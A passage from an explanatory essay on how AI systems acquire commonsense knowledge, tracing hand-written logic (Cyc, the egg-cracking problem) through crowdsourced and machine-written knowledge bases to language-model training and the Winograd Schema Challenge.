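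In *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, a survey of the field, Davis (2017) reports that researchers have solved the frame problem for theories whose causal rules follow a standard pattern. For other theories, people still have to write the frame axioms by hand. Writing more axioms could therefore meet much of this requirement, but it would take extra work.

Hayes devised a good test, listed on Miller and Morgenstern's *Problem Page*, a collection of challenges for commonsense reasoning. Someone loads a gun, heats a branding iron until it is red-hot, or fills a small cup with a volatile poison. Then one of six things happens to the object, such as being left undisturbed for five minutes, sitting on a table in a public place for two years, or being put through a ten-ton stamping mill. Finally, someone uses what is left of it on a turkey called Fred. Five undisturbed minutes would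 cool the iron but wouldn't affect the gun. A program would pass if it predicted what happens to Fred in all 18 cases from general knowledge of guns, heat and liquids, without a rule written for any one case.

### Describing ordinary events

Hayes wanted researchers to stop working on toy examples. In his "Naive Physics Manifesto" (1979), he proposed that they write down, in logic, a large part of what people know about the everyday physical world, and decide later how programs would use it. He expected work on this scale to require new methods. One of his ideas was to treat an object's entire existence as a single four-dimensional shape, its "history", which covers every place it occupies and when. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy objected that histories would be an unnecessary burden in most everyday reasoning, but admitted that it wasn't obvious what should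 replace them.

In 1997, Ernest Davis set a problem that shows how much a finished knowledge base would have to cover. A cook cracks a raw egg on the edge of a glass bowl, pulls the halves of the shell apart over the bowl, and lets the contents fall in with the yolk unbroken. A solution must explain why this works and predict what happens if the bowl is upside down or made of loose-leaf paper, if the egg is hard-boiled, or if the cook tries it with a coconut.

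Three researchers published solutions in logic. Vladimir Lifschitz presented the first in 1998. Morgenstern's *Mid-Sized Axiomatizations of Commonsense Problems* (2001) is 52 journal pages long, and Shanahan's *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning* (2004) is 25. The pages contain explanation as well as axioms, so page counts are only a rough measure of the work. If each of Cyc's 11,000 types of event needed 25 to 52 pages, the total would be 275,000 to 572,000 pages.

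The real figure should be lower, because later events can reuse earlier work. Morgenstern aimed for core theories that would also work for other problems. Davis later wrote a theory of carrying things in an open box, and found that much of it also applied to boxes with lids, boxes with small holes, and trays. But reuse has limits. Johnston and Williams (2007), in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, judged all three egg solutions brittle when the details changed.

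They proposed simulating the egg instead. Their program, Slick, represented an egg with 60 particles joined by 90 springs, and applied gravity, momentum and friction at each instant. When the simulated egg fell on a table, a crack spread along the shell, although nobody had written a rule about cracks. Simulating a hard-boiled egg required only different settings. They had no formal measurements, but in their experience doing the same work in logic was orders of magnitude harder.

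Simulation has the opposite weakness, because it needs details that people don't need. Davis gives the example of a closed can half full of sand. Anyone can tell that the sand will stay inside when you shake the can, but a simulation needs the position of every grain. In logic, one rule about closed containers is enough. A complete system would probably need both logic and simulation.

Even a short inference can take a lot of writing to formalize. A biology textbook describes a lake whose level falls until it splits in two, separating the fish into two populations. To prove that fish from different lakes cannot meet, Davis used eight premises and left out the underlying axioms about space and motion. He called one premise, that a fish is always inside a lake, "something of a cheat", since a fish can leave the water and die. He estimated that an adequate version would be four or five times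 as long.

By 2015, according to Davis and Marcus, researchers had made substantial progress in four areas: taxonomy, time, the effects of actions, and the direction in which quantities change (a bath fills if water enters faster than it drains). Davis's 2017 survey gives a fuller picture:

| Area | What researchers could formalise | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Order, duration and the 13 possible relations between two periods; nearly solved | Fitting the theory to loose everyday phrases |
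| Taxonomy | Kinds, sub-kinds and inherited properties, especially for animals | Sorting events, ideas and social groups, whose boundaries are vague |
| Space | Relations such as touching, overlapping and being inside | Fast reasoning from partial descriptions of shape |
| Physics | Scattered cases, such as an overflowing bath | A general framework |
| Minds | Statements about who knows or believes what | How much people work out from what they know |
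| Biology, institutions and language | Very little | Most of it |

Adding more assertions would not be enough to close the gap in the theory of minds. A program that assumes people see every consequence of what they know will predict that anyone who knows the rules of chess plays perfectly. But if it assumes nothing about their reasoning, it cannot infer that someone who knows that Paris is in France and London is in England also knows that London is in England and Paris is in France. A useful theory has to lie between these extremes, and Davis considered none of the existing theories satisfactory.

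The best test of a description is how much work it takes to adapt it to each variant of the situation. McCarthy called the ability to absorb changes without rewriting "elaboration tolerance". Davis (1998), in *The Naive Physics Perplex*, used the example of a gardener who ties a delicate plant to a stake. People can immediately say what would happen if the stake were also made of string. A knowledge base passes if it can do the same with an assertion or two about string, rather than another 25 pages. More writing could meet this requirement for solid objects and perhaps liquids, but in the other areas somebody has to invent a theory first.

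### Finding what is relevant

A program with 30 million assertions has to ignore nearly all of them when it reasons, just as a person who smells smoke ignores what they know about the capital of Peru. Davis notes that philosophers and psychologists often use the name "frame problem" for this difficulty instead. Thirty million assertions form about 450 trillion pairs, so a program that tried a billion pairs a second would need more than five days for the first step of an argument. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a program has about a quarter of a second to reply in conversation.

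No real system searches so crudely. An index can pick out just the assertions that mention smoke, and Cyc relies on more than a thousand specialised modules. Engineers check chips and software for faults using programs that can handle logical problems with millions of parts. But in those problems, someone has already listed everything that might matter. A system with common sense would have to produce the list itself, because what matters depends on the situation. The capital of Peru, for example, would matter if the smoke were there.

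A fair test would ask a program the same questions twice, once with only the assertions they require and once with millions of others added. The answers should stay the same and take hardly any longer. Project Halo came closest to such a test. Cycorp's system had by far the largest knowledge base and was by far the slowest, though other differences between the systems explain some of the gap in speed. Unlike the first two requirements, this one becomes harder to meet as people write more assertions. It helps to know which assertions proved useful in similar cases, and a program can learn that from its own past searches more easily than people can write it down.

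### McDermott's recantation

Drew McDermott had worked on the logical programme. Reichgelt (1987), reviewing the dispute, listed him with Hayes and McCarthy among those who had held the "logicist" position. McDermott gave it up in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). He argued that Hayes's plan to write the knowledge first and design the programs later made sense only if most thinking was deduction, or close to it. Deduction finds what must be true if the premises are. Someone who sees puddles all over the street and concludes that it rained is not deducing it, since a burst pipe would also explain them. If most thinking works this way, a list of true statements does not determine what a program should conclude from them. The program's builders therefore cannot tell whether they have written the right statements until they know how the program will use them.

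The journal published McDermott's paper with replies. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with the criticisms but objected to giving up the method's attractions as well. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough, and compared him to a child who has good reasons to doubt Santa Claus but hopes someone will find a flaw in them. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, asked what "logicism" was supposed to mean. McCarthy accepted in a draft response, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), that some of the difficulties were real, including the frame and qualification problems. He remained optimistic, but thought that solving them all might take a long time.

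McDermott's argument bears directly on Lenat's hypothesis that machines lack only knowledge. Cyc's history supports McDermott on one point, since its staff had to write special reasoning methods as well as assertions. But his critique did not drive logic out of AI. Davis attributes logic's decline entirely to the success of programs that learn from large collections of text, a success McDermott neither expected nor welcomed.

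### Weighing evidence

Suppose that Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither rule is more specific than the other, so a program that relies on defaults has no reason to prefer either conclusion about whether he was a pacifist. Hanks and McDermott thought it was right not to choose in this case, but jurors, doctors and parents often have to choose when rules conflict.

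Davis lists 14 kinds of uncertain inference in ordinary life. They include inference from frequencies (most Parisians speak French, so Pierre, a Parisian, probably does), inference to the best explanation, and inference from silence (you don't have a younger brother, because you would have heard about him by now). No accepted theory explains how they fit together. Probability is the oldest and most successful candidate, but hardly anyone had connected it to formal theories of common sense by 2017.

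In one of Davis's challenges on the *Problem Page*, a man says he saw a murder. A program should infer that his evidence is stronger if the scene was well lit, or if he was sober, already knew the accused, is testifying under oath, has no convictions for perjury, or is not an enemy of the accused. Six short rules would meet the challenge as Davis set it. A harder version would mix the conditions, for example by comparing a sober enemy who saw the murder at noon with a drunk stranger who saw it under a street lamp.

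Six yes-or-no conditions have 64 combinations. If each condition affected the strength of the evidence independently, a program would need only six numbers. But the conditions interact. For example, poor light matters less when the witness has known the accused for years. Lenat and Marcus suggest rules of thumb for competing arguments, such as preferring recent arguments to stale ones and experts' arguments to novices'. These rules conflict when the expert's argument is stale and the novice's is recent. People can write down which considerations matter, but the weights have to come from data about how often such witnesses were right. Cyc's builders had no such data, which is partly why they dropped most of their certainty numbers.

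### Learning from text

Davis's survey opens with a newspaper-style account of the morning in 1911 when the *Mona Lisa* "vanished" from the Louvre. The passage never states that anyone stole the painting. Readers infer the theft because they know that paintings cannot disappear or walk away, and they take "vanished" as a figure of speech. Davis wrote in 2017 that researchers did not know how to represent all the knowledge needed to understand even this passage.

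A program at the crossover point would have to understand such passages and add what it learned to its own knowledge base, with nobody checking. At the accuracy Cyc reached in 2006, 500 of every 1,000 new assertions would be false. To reduce the false share to 1%, the program would have to find and remove about 495 of those 500 without losing any true ones.

Contradictions would expose some of the errors, but a contradiction shows only that at least one of the assertions involved is false. Logicians have worked out principles for withdrawing beliefs consistently, but a program also needs some idea of which belief to give up first. Lenat and Marcus want it to record where each assertion came from, and to tell users when it has to retract an earlier answer. With such a record, a program that found ten mistakes in one book could lower its confidence in the rest of that book. The record would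 not help with the program's own misreadings, because it can misread a reliable source and attribute a false statement to it.

A finished knowledge base would have to be able to learn from books, though hand-written assertions might help it reach that point. The test is to leave the program alone with a shelf of textbooks, then ask it some questions that require the new material and some that it could already answer. A program at the crossover point would learn from the books as fast as its staff could write assertions, without getting worse on the old questions.

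### What people cannot put into words

A cook knows how hard to tap an egg, but she might explain it as "firmly, but not too hard", which is true but of little use to a machine. Johnston and Williams had the same trouble with Slick. Its laws of motion came from school physics, but the most tedious part was adjusting the stiffness and breaking point of the simulated shell until it cracked as it should. They hoped that a learning program would do this in future, and eventually a robot that measured real objects.

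Perception is just as hard to describe. Another of Hayes's challenges is to define a handle so that a program can recognise one from a rough description of its shape. The definition should exclude a blunt cone sticking out of a drawer, but include a cone with its wide end outwards and a piece of rope. A long enough definition might cover these cases, but the program would still need somebody to describe the shape, whereas a person can see it. Shanahan raised this problem in his egg paper, where he asked how a robot's interactions with the world might give its symbols their meaning.

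General knowledge reduces the practice a learner needs. Lenat and Marcus point out that a person learns to clean a hotel room after a modest amount of experience, while a robot of 2023 might need an enormous number of spills to learn the same job. Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue observe that you can expect groceries to stay in a bag while knowing very little about the shape of either. But children learn how containers work very early, and nobody teaches them axioms. Some jobs need little or no physical skill, but human-level intelligence as Muehlhauser defined it covers 95% of occupations, including many that involve lifting, cutting and repairing things.

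The *Problem Page* also has a suitable test for this requirement, in which a humanoid robot in an economy seat has to eat an airline meal with its elbows close to its chest. It must open each sealed container, find somewhere to put the lid, spill nothing, and use its fingers for asparagus but not for chicken. Written knowledge could include the rule about asparagus, but the robot would have to practise peeling the foil off the water without spilling it on its neighbour.

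## Could volunteers, web crawlers or language models write the facts instead?

Trained staff took about 80 minutes to write each general rule in Cyc, so other researchers looked for cheaper ways to write down common sense. They asked the public for statements, ran programs over web pages, paid strangers a few cents a statement and, by 2021, had language models write the statements. All these methods produced knowledge bases of roughly a million statements or more, for far less than Cyc cost. Language models did it so cheaply that they weaken the case for writing facts down to give a machine common sense.

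### Volunteers

Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened its website to the public in 2000. Visitors typed in things that everybody knows, such as "A coat is used for keeping warm". Marvin Minsky, one of the project's founders, had taken part in the 1983 estimate that common sense came to about a million facts. When the project ended in 2016, more than 15,000 volunteers had contributed over a million English statements.

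Volunteers did not have to learn a formal language, but a program cannot reason directly with English sentences. The researchers therefore matched the sentences against common patterns and turned them into ConceptNet, a network of short phrases joined by about 20 relations. The statement about coats becomes a link called UsedFor between "coat" and "keep warm". Free-form sentences were hard to convert, so the site later gave volunteers blanks to fill in.

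ConceptNet grew further by absorbing dictionaries and other databases, including some of the free part of Cyc. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, counted 3.4 million English statements in version 5.7, but 90% of them dealt with categories and the meanings of words. Paid raters in their study accepted 88.6% of a sample from the commonsense part as true or likely.

### An IQ test for ConceptNet

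In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave ConceptNet 4 the verbal part of a standard intelligence test for children aged four to seven. The test is not multiple choice, and a psychologist normally gives it in person. Its questions are secret, so the researchers published made-up examples in the same style.

When asked "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?", for example, ConceptNet and its companion program, AnalogySpace, answered that sunscreen is used for "box". ConceptNet's language tools first reduced the question to two concepts, "put sunscreen" and "summer". AnalogySpace held a large table with a row for each concept and a column for each property. "Steering wheel", for instance, might have +1 under "is part of a car" and −1 under "is alive". The program compressed the table to its 500 strongest patterns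 so that it could infer a concept's likely properties from similar concepts, even if no volunteer had entered them. It then scored every property against the two concepts and returned the highest-scoring one that suited a "why" question.

It did better on "Why do we shower?" (to become clean) and "Where can you find a penguin?" (at a zoo). The table gives its scores on the real test, marked as if a child who had just turned four had taken it. The average score for children of that age is 10.

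| Subtest | Example in the same style | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ___ | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

The standard combination of three subtests gave ConceptNet a verbal IQ of 100, average for a four-year-old. The same answers would give a five-year-old 88 and a seven-year-old 72. These figures could easily have been different. Other combinations of subtests put ConceptNet anywhere from the 21st to the 79th percentile of four-year-olds, and a minor software update had lowered its similarities score from 19 to 13.

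The mistakes are more informative than the total. Asked where food goes when you swallow it, ConceptNet answered "refrigerator". Asked what a saw is used for, it answered that an eye is used to see, because the language tools had treated "saw" as a form of "see". The clues in another question described a big yellowish-brown cat that lives in Africa and whose males have manes. ConceptNet's five best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat.

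Ohlsson and colleagues warned against concluding that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They were right, since few four-year-olds would make its mistake about the lion. The program was told that the answer was a cat, but it still ranked "farm" above "cat". Better language tools would have fixed its error about the saw, but this one was a failure of inference. Having a million statements did not give the program a method for using them, which fits McDermott's objection to writing the knowledge first.

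The researchers had also hoped to test Cyc, but could get it to answer only a few of their sample questions. They thought Cyc experts might have done better, so the result is weak evidence about what Cyc knew.

### Extraction from the web

The web already contains far more sentences than volunteers will ever type. NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a project at Carnegie Mellon University, collected facts from the web in a loop. A program of this kind might start with a few known cities, find phrases that often surround their names, such as "the mayor of", and use those phrases to find more cities, which then lead it to more phrases. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists NELL at 12 million assertions in a size comparison.

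Errors in the loop produce more errors. Suppose the program files "internet cookies" under baked goods. It then treats "I deleted my" as a phrase people use about baked goods, and adds emails and photographs to the list. If 5% of the facts go wrong in each round, and everything learned from a wrong fact is also wrong, after ten rounds only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the new facts are correct. This estimate is pessimistic, because a program can sometimes learn a true fact from a false one.

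Common sense is especially hard to extract from text because people so rarely state it. They are more likely to mention a black sheep than a white one, so a program that counts mentions will overestimate how many sheep are black. WebChild, a knowledge base that records properties such as the shape and taste of things, drew on web text despite this problem. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) decided against extraction for this reason and paid people to write the facts in *ATOMIC* instead.

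Extraction produces very large collections, but accuracy is harder to achieve. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes ASER, which has 64 million relations between everyday events, taken automatically from 11 billion words and word fragments. TransOMCS has 18.5 million statements, which a program derived from the grammar of sentences on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. When Hwang and colleagues gave a sample of these statements to the raters who had judged ConceptNet, the raters accepted only 41.7%.

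### Paid crowds

ATOMIC is a collection of if-then statements about everyday events. Sap and colleagues took 24,313 events from stories, books and other texts, and replaced the people in them with X and Y. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, more than $12 an hour to say what usually comes before and after each event. For "X makes Y's coffee", the answers included:

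- X wanted to be helpful.
- X needs to put the coffee in the filter.
- X adds cream and sugar.
- Y will be grateful.

Up to three workers answered each question, giving up to four answers each. This produced 877,108 statements, and other workers judged 86.2% of a sample valid. An expanded version in 2020 had 1.33 million statements, including unusual uses for objects (a popcorn bucket can be a hat) and obstacles to plans (X wants a cat but is allergic). Raters accepted 91.3% of that version, the highest share among the four collections Hwang and colleagues compared. They left out Cyc because the only licence still available was commercial and cost over $1 million.

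Much of ATOMIC is the kind of knowledge Lenat's staff wrote down for Napoleon and Wellington, but in a looser form. For "X drinks coffee", workers could enter both "X needed to brew coffee" and "X needed to buy coffee". A person understands that either is enough. A program that treated both as necessary conditions would conclude that nobody can drink coffee at a friend's house. Cyc's staff would have to work out how the two statements relate, which is part of why their rules cost more.

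Paying more workers could not cover everything either. Hwang and colleagues argued that hand-built collections "will never achieve the coverage necessary" for every situation. They proposed using these collections to train language models, which can respond to events nobody listed.

### Language models as authors

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), West, Bhagavatula and colleagues had a language model write the statements too. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3, released the year before, short lists of sample events to continue, and it produced 165,000 new events. They then had it complete sentences about what each event required, caused or could be stopped by. This produced 6.5 million statements in ATOMIC's style for about $6,000, or 0.1 cents each. They estimated that the human-written ones had cost about 6 cents each.

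Raters accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's statements, against 86.8% of comparable human-written ones. The researchers then had people judge 10,000 statements and used most of those judgments to train a small classifier to filter out bad ones. It rejected errors such as "X cannot find his shirt, so X is wearing a shirt". The strictest filter left 2.5 million statements, and raters accepted 96.4% of them. This filtered collection was still about four times the size of the human-written one, and it was more accurate.

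GPT-3's statements were not clearly more useful than human-written ones. In *CAR* (2023), models trained only on GPT-3's statements did no better on five sets of commonsense questions than models trained on ATOMIC, a smaller collection written by people. Rating statements one at a time evidently doesn't capture some qualities of the whole collection, such as its variety.

The largest machine-written knowledge bases are the GPTKB series, which a group based at TU Dresden began in 2024. To build them, a language model first lists facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Any new names among the objects, such as his university, go into a queue, and the model lists facts about those. This repeats until the model has covered millions of names, without looking anything up.

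GPTKB has the same weakness as NELL's loop because each round builds on the model's earlier answers. In the 2024 version, the share of named things that Hu and colleagues could confirm online fell from round to round before levelling off at about 70% by the tenth. Fictional characters were a particular problem, since the model kept inventing names such as Agent 71 and Agent 72.

Later versions used stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) got 100 million statements from GPT-4.1, of which 75.5% were true and 19.5% false. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1 for a version that also distinguishes between things with the same name, such as the city of Munich and the film *Munich*. It has 309 separate entries called "Faculty of Law". The researchers checked 200 of its 38.4 million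 statements by hand and found that 94.5% were true and 2% false.

Part of that improvement comes from the test, because entries in the new version have short descriptions that help a judge see what a statement is about. In *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), an automatic judge rated 92.8% of statements true with the descriptions but only 80% without them. The 80% figure is probably the fairer comparison with the previous version's 75.5%. On the same basis, the share of false statements still fell from 19.5% to 7.7%.

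The process took 70 days and produced more statements than Cyc had gathered in 38 years, but of a different kind. GPTKB follows named things, so it mostly contains encyclopedia material, whereas Cyc was meant to hold the common sense that encyclopedias leave out. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found that 19% of the entries in version 1.5 were about people, followed by films and companies at a few per cent or less. GPT-3's statements about events are closer to Cyc's common sense, as are newer collections such as *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), which extracts cultural common sense from language models.

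### The cost of a statement

Paulheim (2018), in *How much is a triple?*, estimated that a statement in a hand-built knowledge base costs $2 to $6, and put Cyc in that range. Automatically built ones cost 1 to 15 cents a statement. Language models have since brought the price down much further:

| Knowledge base | Who or what wrote it | Statements | Judged correct | Cost per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
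| Cyc | Trained staff | 30 million | Not published | $2 to $6 |
| ATOMIC, 2020 version | Mostly paid crowd workers | 1.33 million | 91.3% | About 6 cents |
| GPT-3's statements, filtered | GPT-3 | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 0.24 cents |
| GPTKB, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 31%, with another 61% plausible | 0.0035 cents |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 75.5% | 0.014 cents |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 94.5% | 0.018 cents |

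On these figures, a statement in Cyc cost at least 10,000 times as much as one in GPTKB 2.0. This comparison favors the language models because it counts only the fees for using a model, not the far larger cost of training it, and because one general rule in Cyc can replace many simple facts, as the rule about occupations did. GPTKB has no such rules and has difficulty representing facts that involve more than two things. To record that Chemnitz is 75 km from Dresden, GPT-5.1 created a relation called "distanceToDresden", which can't be used to record the distance to Leipzig.

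Even so, these differences don't narrow the cost gap enough to restore the old argument about labour. In 2018, Lenat was aiming for 100 million statements, which would cost about $18,000 at GPTKB 2.0's price. If checking and rewriting made each statement a hundred times more expensive, the total would be $1.8 million, less than 1% of what Cyc cost.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Copying facts that a language model wrote from memory into a database gives that model no knowledge it lacked. GPT-5.1 listed the facts in GPTKB 2.0 without reference books or a search engine, so it could already have given any true statement there in answer to a question. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026), which presents a tool that lets anyone build such a knowledge base on a chosen topic, calls the result a "lower bound" on what the model holds, because other prompts might bring out more.

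This removes Lenat's reason for writing the first facts by hand. A language model that can write the entries has already learned them from text during training. Learning from data, rather than hand-coding, has largely removed the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck for simple facts.

West and colleagues found an apparent exception. They trained a model about a hundredth the size of GPT-3 on the filtered statements GPT-3 had written, then asked both models to complete statements about events they had not seen. Raters accepted 87.5% of the small model's answers and 73.3% of GPT-3's. The small model did better than the source of its training statements partly because the filter drew on thousands of human judgments about which statements were good. People still contributed knowledge, but they did so by judging a sample of the machine's statements instead of writing them all.

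A logic program like Cyc could also gain knowledge by importing machine-written statements, though someone would still have to add the general rules and exceptions that these collections lack. If such a program reached human level, most of its facts would have come from a language model's training data. Written knowledge might still make a language model's answers easier to check or correct, but that is a much smaller role than supplying a machine's common sense.

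## How do systems trained on data acquire common sense that nobody wrote down for them?

GPT-3's developers trained it to predict the next piece of text, without ever giving it a list of facts about coffee or shirts. Commonsense knowledge helps with that prediction.

### Learning by prediction

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then checks the probability of the token that actually follows, and tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

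L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A token adds 0 to the sum if p is 1, and 4.6 if p is 0.01.

Suppose the training text contains "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too small" and also "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too large". Three imaginary models predict the last word of each:

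| What the model has picked up | p("small") in the first sentence | p("large") in the second | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words about size often follow "is too" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| "Large" follows it more often than "small" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Things don't fit into smaller containers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Only the third model's predictions depend on which object is supposed to go inside which, and it has by far the lowest loss.

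A model's weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions. After each batch of text, the training procedure calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, a measure of prediction error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This pushes up the score for the correct word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word, so badly predicted words cause the largest corrections.

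A model could also lower its loss on these sentences by memorising them. But other sentences are about pianos and doorways, feet and shoes, or cars and garages, and one regularity about size and containment improves the predictions for all of them. The formula does not guarantee that training will find this regularity instead of a large collection of shortcuts, so researchers have to test whether it did.

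Learning by prediction overcomes Lenat's objection that a program without common sense would misread the text it was supposed to learn from. The text supplies the correct answer at every step, so each wrong prediction leads to a small correction, and a model can start with spelling and common phrases, which require no common sense. When Cyc misread a sentence, it was left with a false assertion and no automatic way to detect the mistake. This difference helps explain why ordinary writing proved more useful to learning machines than Cyc's tidier contents, contrary to what Hanson predicted in 2008.

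### What people leave out

Lenat's other objection was that common sense is mostly missing from text. People tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what is normal, which researchers have since measured and call reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives two examples from work by Gordon and Van Durme. Writers seldom mention that grass is green, and plane crashes appear in news reports far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. In Google's collection of scanned books, the phrase "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana", according to *The World of an Octopus* (2021).

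A program that only counted phrases would therefore get bananas wrong, and early language models did. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested whether larger models had the same problem. It used human judgments about the colours of 521 objects, 198 of which, such as carrots, have one typical colour. Each model had to choose among eleven colours.

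| Method | Correct on objects with one typical colour |
|---|---|
| Counting phrases in Google's books | 43.9% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 40.4% |
| PaLM, 8 billion weights | 53.0% |
| PaLM, 62 billion weights | 73.2% |
| PaLM, 540 billion weights | 80.8% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 82.3% |

Five worked examples preceded each question given to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The answers from larger versions of PaLM agreed more with human judgments and slightly less with the phrase counts. Liu and colleagues also reviewed ten of the largest model's answers that had been scored as errors, and found only one that was clearly wrong, which said that picnic baskets are red.

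Without the worked examples, the largest PaLM model got only 53%. Five examples cannot teach a model the colours of nearly two hundred other objects. The examples probably showed it that the question was about the typical colour, whereas by default it continued the sentence as a writer might.

Text contains a lot of indirect evidence about what is normal. A story in which someone leaves green bananas on a windowsill for a few days implies that ripe ones look different. Liu and colleagues suggested that large models might make better use of longer passages like this, or of words like "most", but could not tell which explanation was right. Cycorp's staff used to look through texts for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. A model without that common sense will tend to predict badly in those places, so training corrects it there. Lenat was right that people seldom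 state common sense, but he underestimated how much of it a learner could infer from what they do say.

Reporting bias still affects language models. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) describes a 2020 study by Shwartz and Choi, who found that models of that period estimated the plausibility of unspoken, everyday events better than earlier methods did, but overestimated very rare events. Later models separate possible events from impossible ones more reliably than likely events from unlikely ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) attributes this to what people choose to write about. Hardly anyone describes a laptop buying a teacher, so models correctly give that event a low probability. Unlikely events are newsworthy, so they appear in text more often than their real frequency warrants. People who depend on language for the same information can have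 similar gaps. For example, blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals match the poor information about colour in sighted people's speech.

The clearest remaining gaps left by what people don't write down are in systems that learn from captioned pictures. People caption a photograph "at the game today!" without counting the players or mentioning who is to the left of whom. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge web collection, describe where things are in relation to each other. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. They tested models trained on this collection by asking whether one object was on, under, left of or right of another. The models scored 26% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%, and the largest model did worse than the smallest. Larger models and more captions did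 help with counting, but not enough to make reaching human accuracy practical.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Lenat's puzzle about the police and the demonstrators is a variant of an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on understanding language. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such puzzles as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues tell the history of Levesque's test in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Several of them had helped to create or run the test, and Kocijan had built one of the first programs to do well on it.

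Each Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. A program that uses a simple trick, such as always picking the nearest noun, gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is unsuitable because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

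Good schemas were hard to write because both sentences had to sound natural and English restricts what a pronoun can refer to. Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. The standard collection has 285 sentences, and many researchers use only the first 273.

The test's only public contest took place in 2016. Six programs tried 60 pronoun problems, mostly taken from existing writing because schemas were so scarce. The best program, which used a neural network, scored 58%. Most of the others relied on explicit knowledge their builders had supplied for the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Cyc did not compete, so this is poor evidence about it, but the results show that a small store of written facts helped little with sentences its builders had not seen.

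Language models solved the problem in about three years. One way to use them is to replace the pronoun with each candidate noun. For "because it is too large", the program calculates how probable "is too large" is after "because the trophy" and after "because the suitcase", then picks the noun that gives the higher probability. The model can therefore answer using the probabilities it learned during training.

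| Date | Test | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 pronoun problems | Best of six contestants | 58% |
| 2018 | 285 Winograd sentences | First system to beat chance | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 Winograd sentences | Kocijan's language model | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | 273 Winograd sentences | RoBERTa, a language model | 90.1% |

The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). People score around 95%.

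RoBERTa reached its score after extra training on hand-written material, though not of Lenat's kind. The material came from *WinoGrande* (2019), a much larger collection of problems in the same style. Crowd workers wrote its 44,000 problems, each with a blank to fill from two options. In a typical one, a door opens more loudly than a window because "the _ had less grease on its hinges".

The researchers then removed problems that could be solved from statistical patterns without understanding them. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) explains that they used RoBERTa to turn each problem into a list of numbers and trained many simple classifiers on random subsets of those lists. If more than 75% of the classifiers solved a problem they had not trained on, it probably contained such a pattern. Repeating this process left 12,282 problems. People got 94% right,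 and the best model of 2019 got 79.1%.

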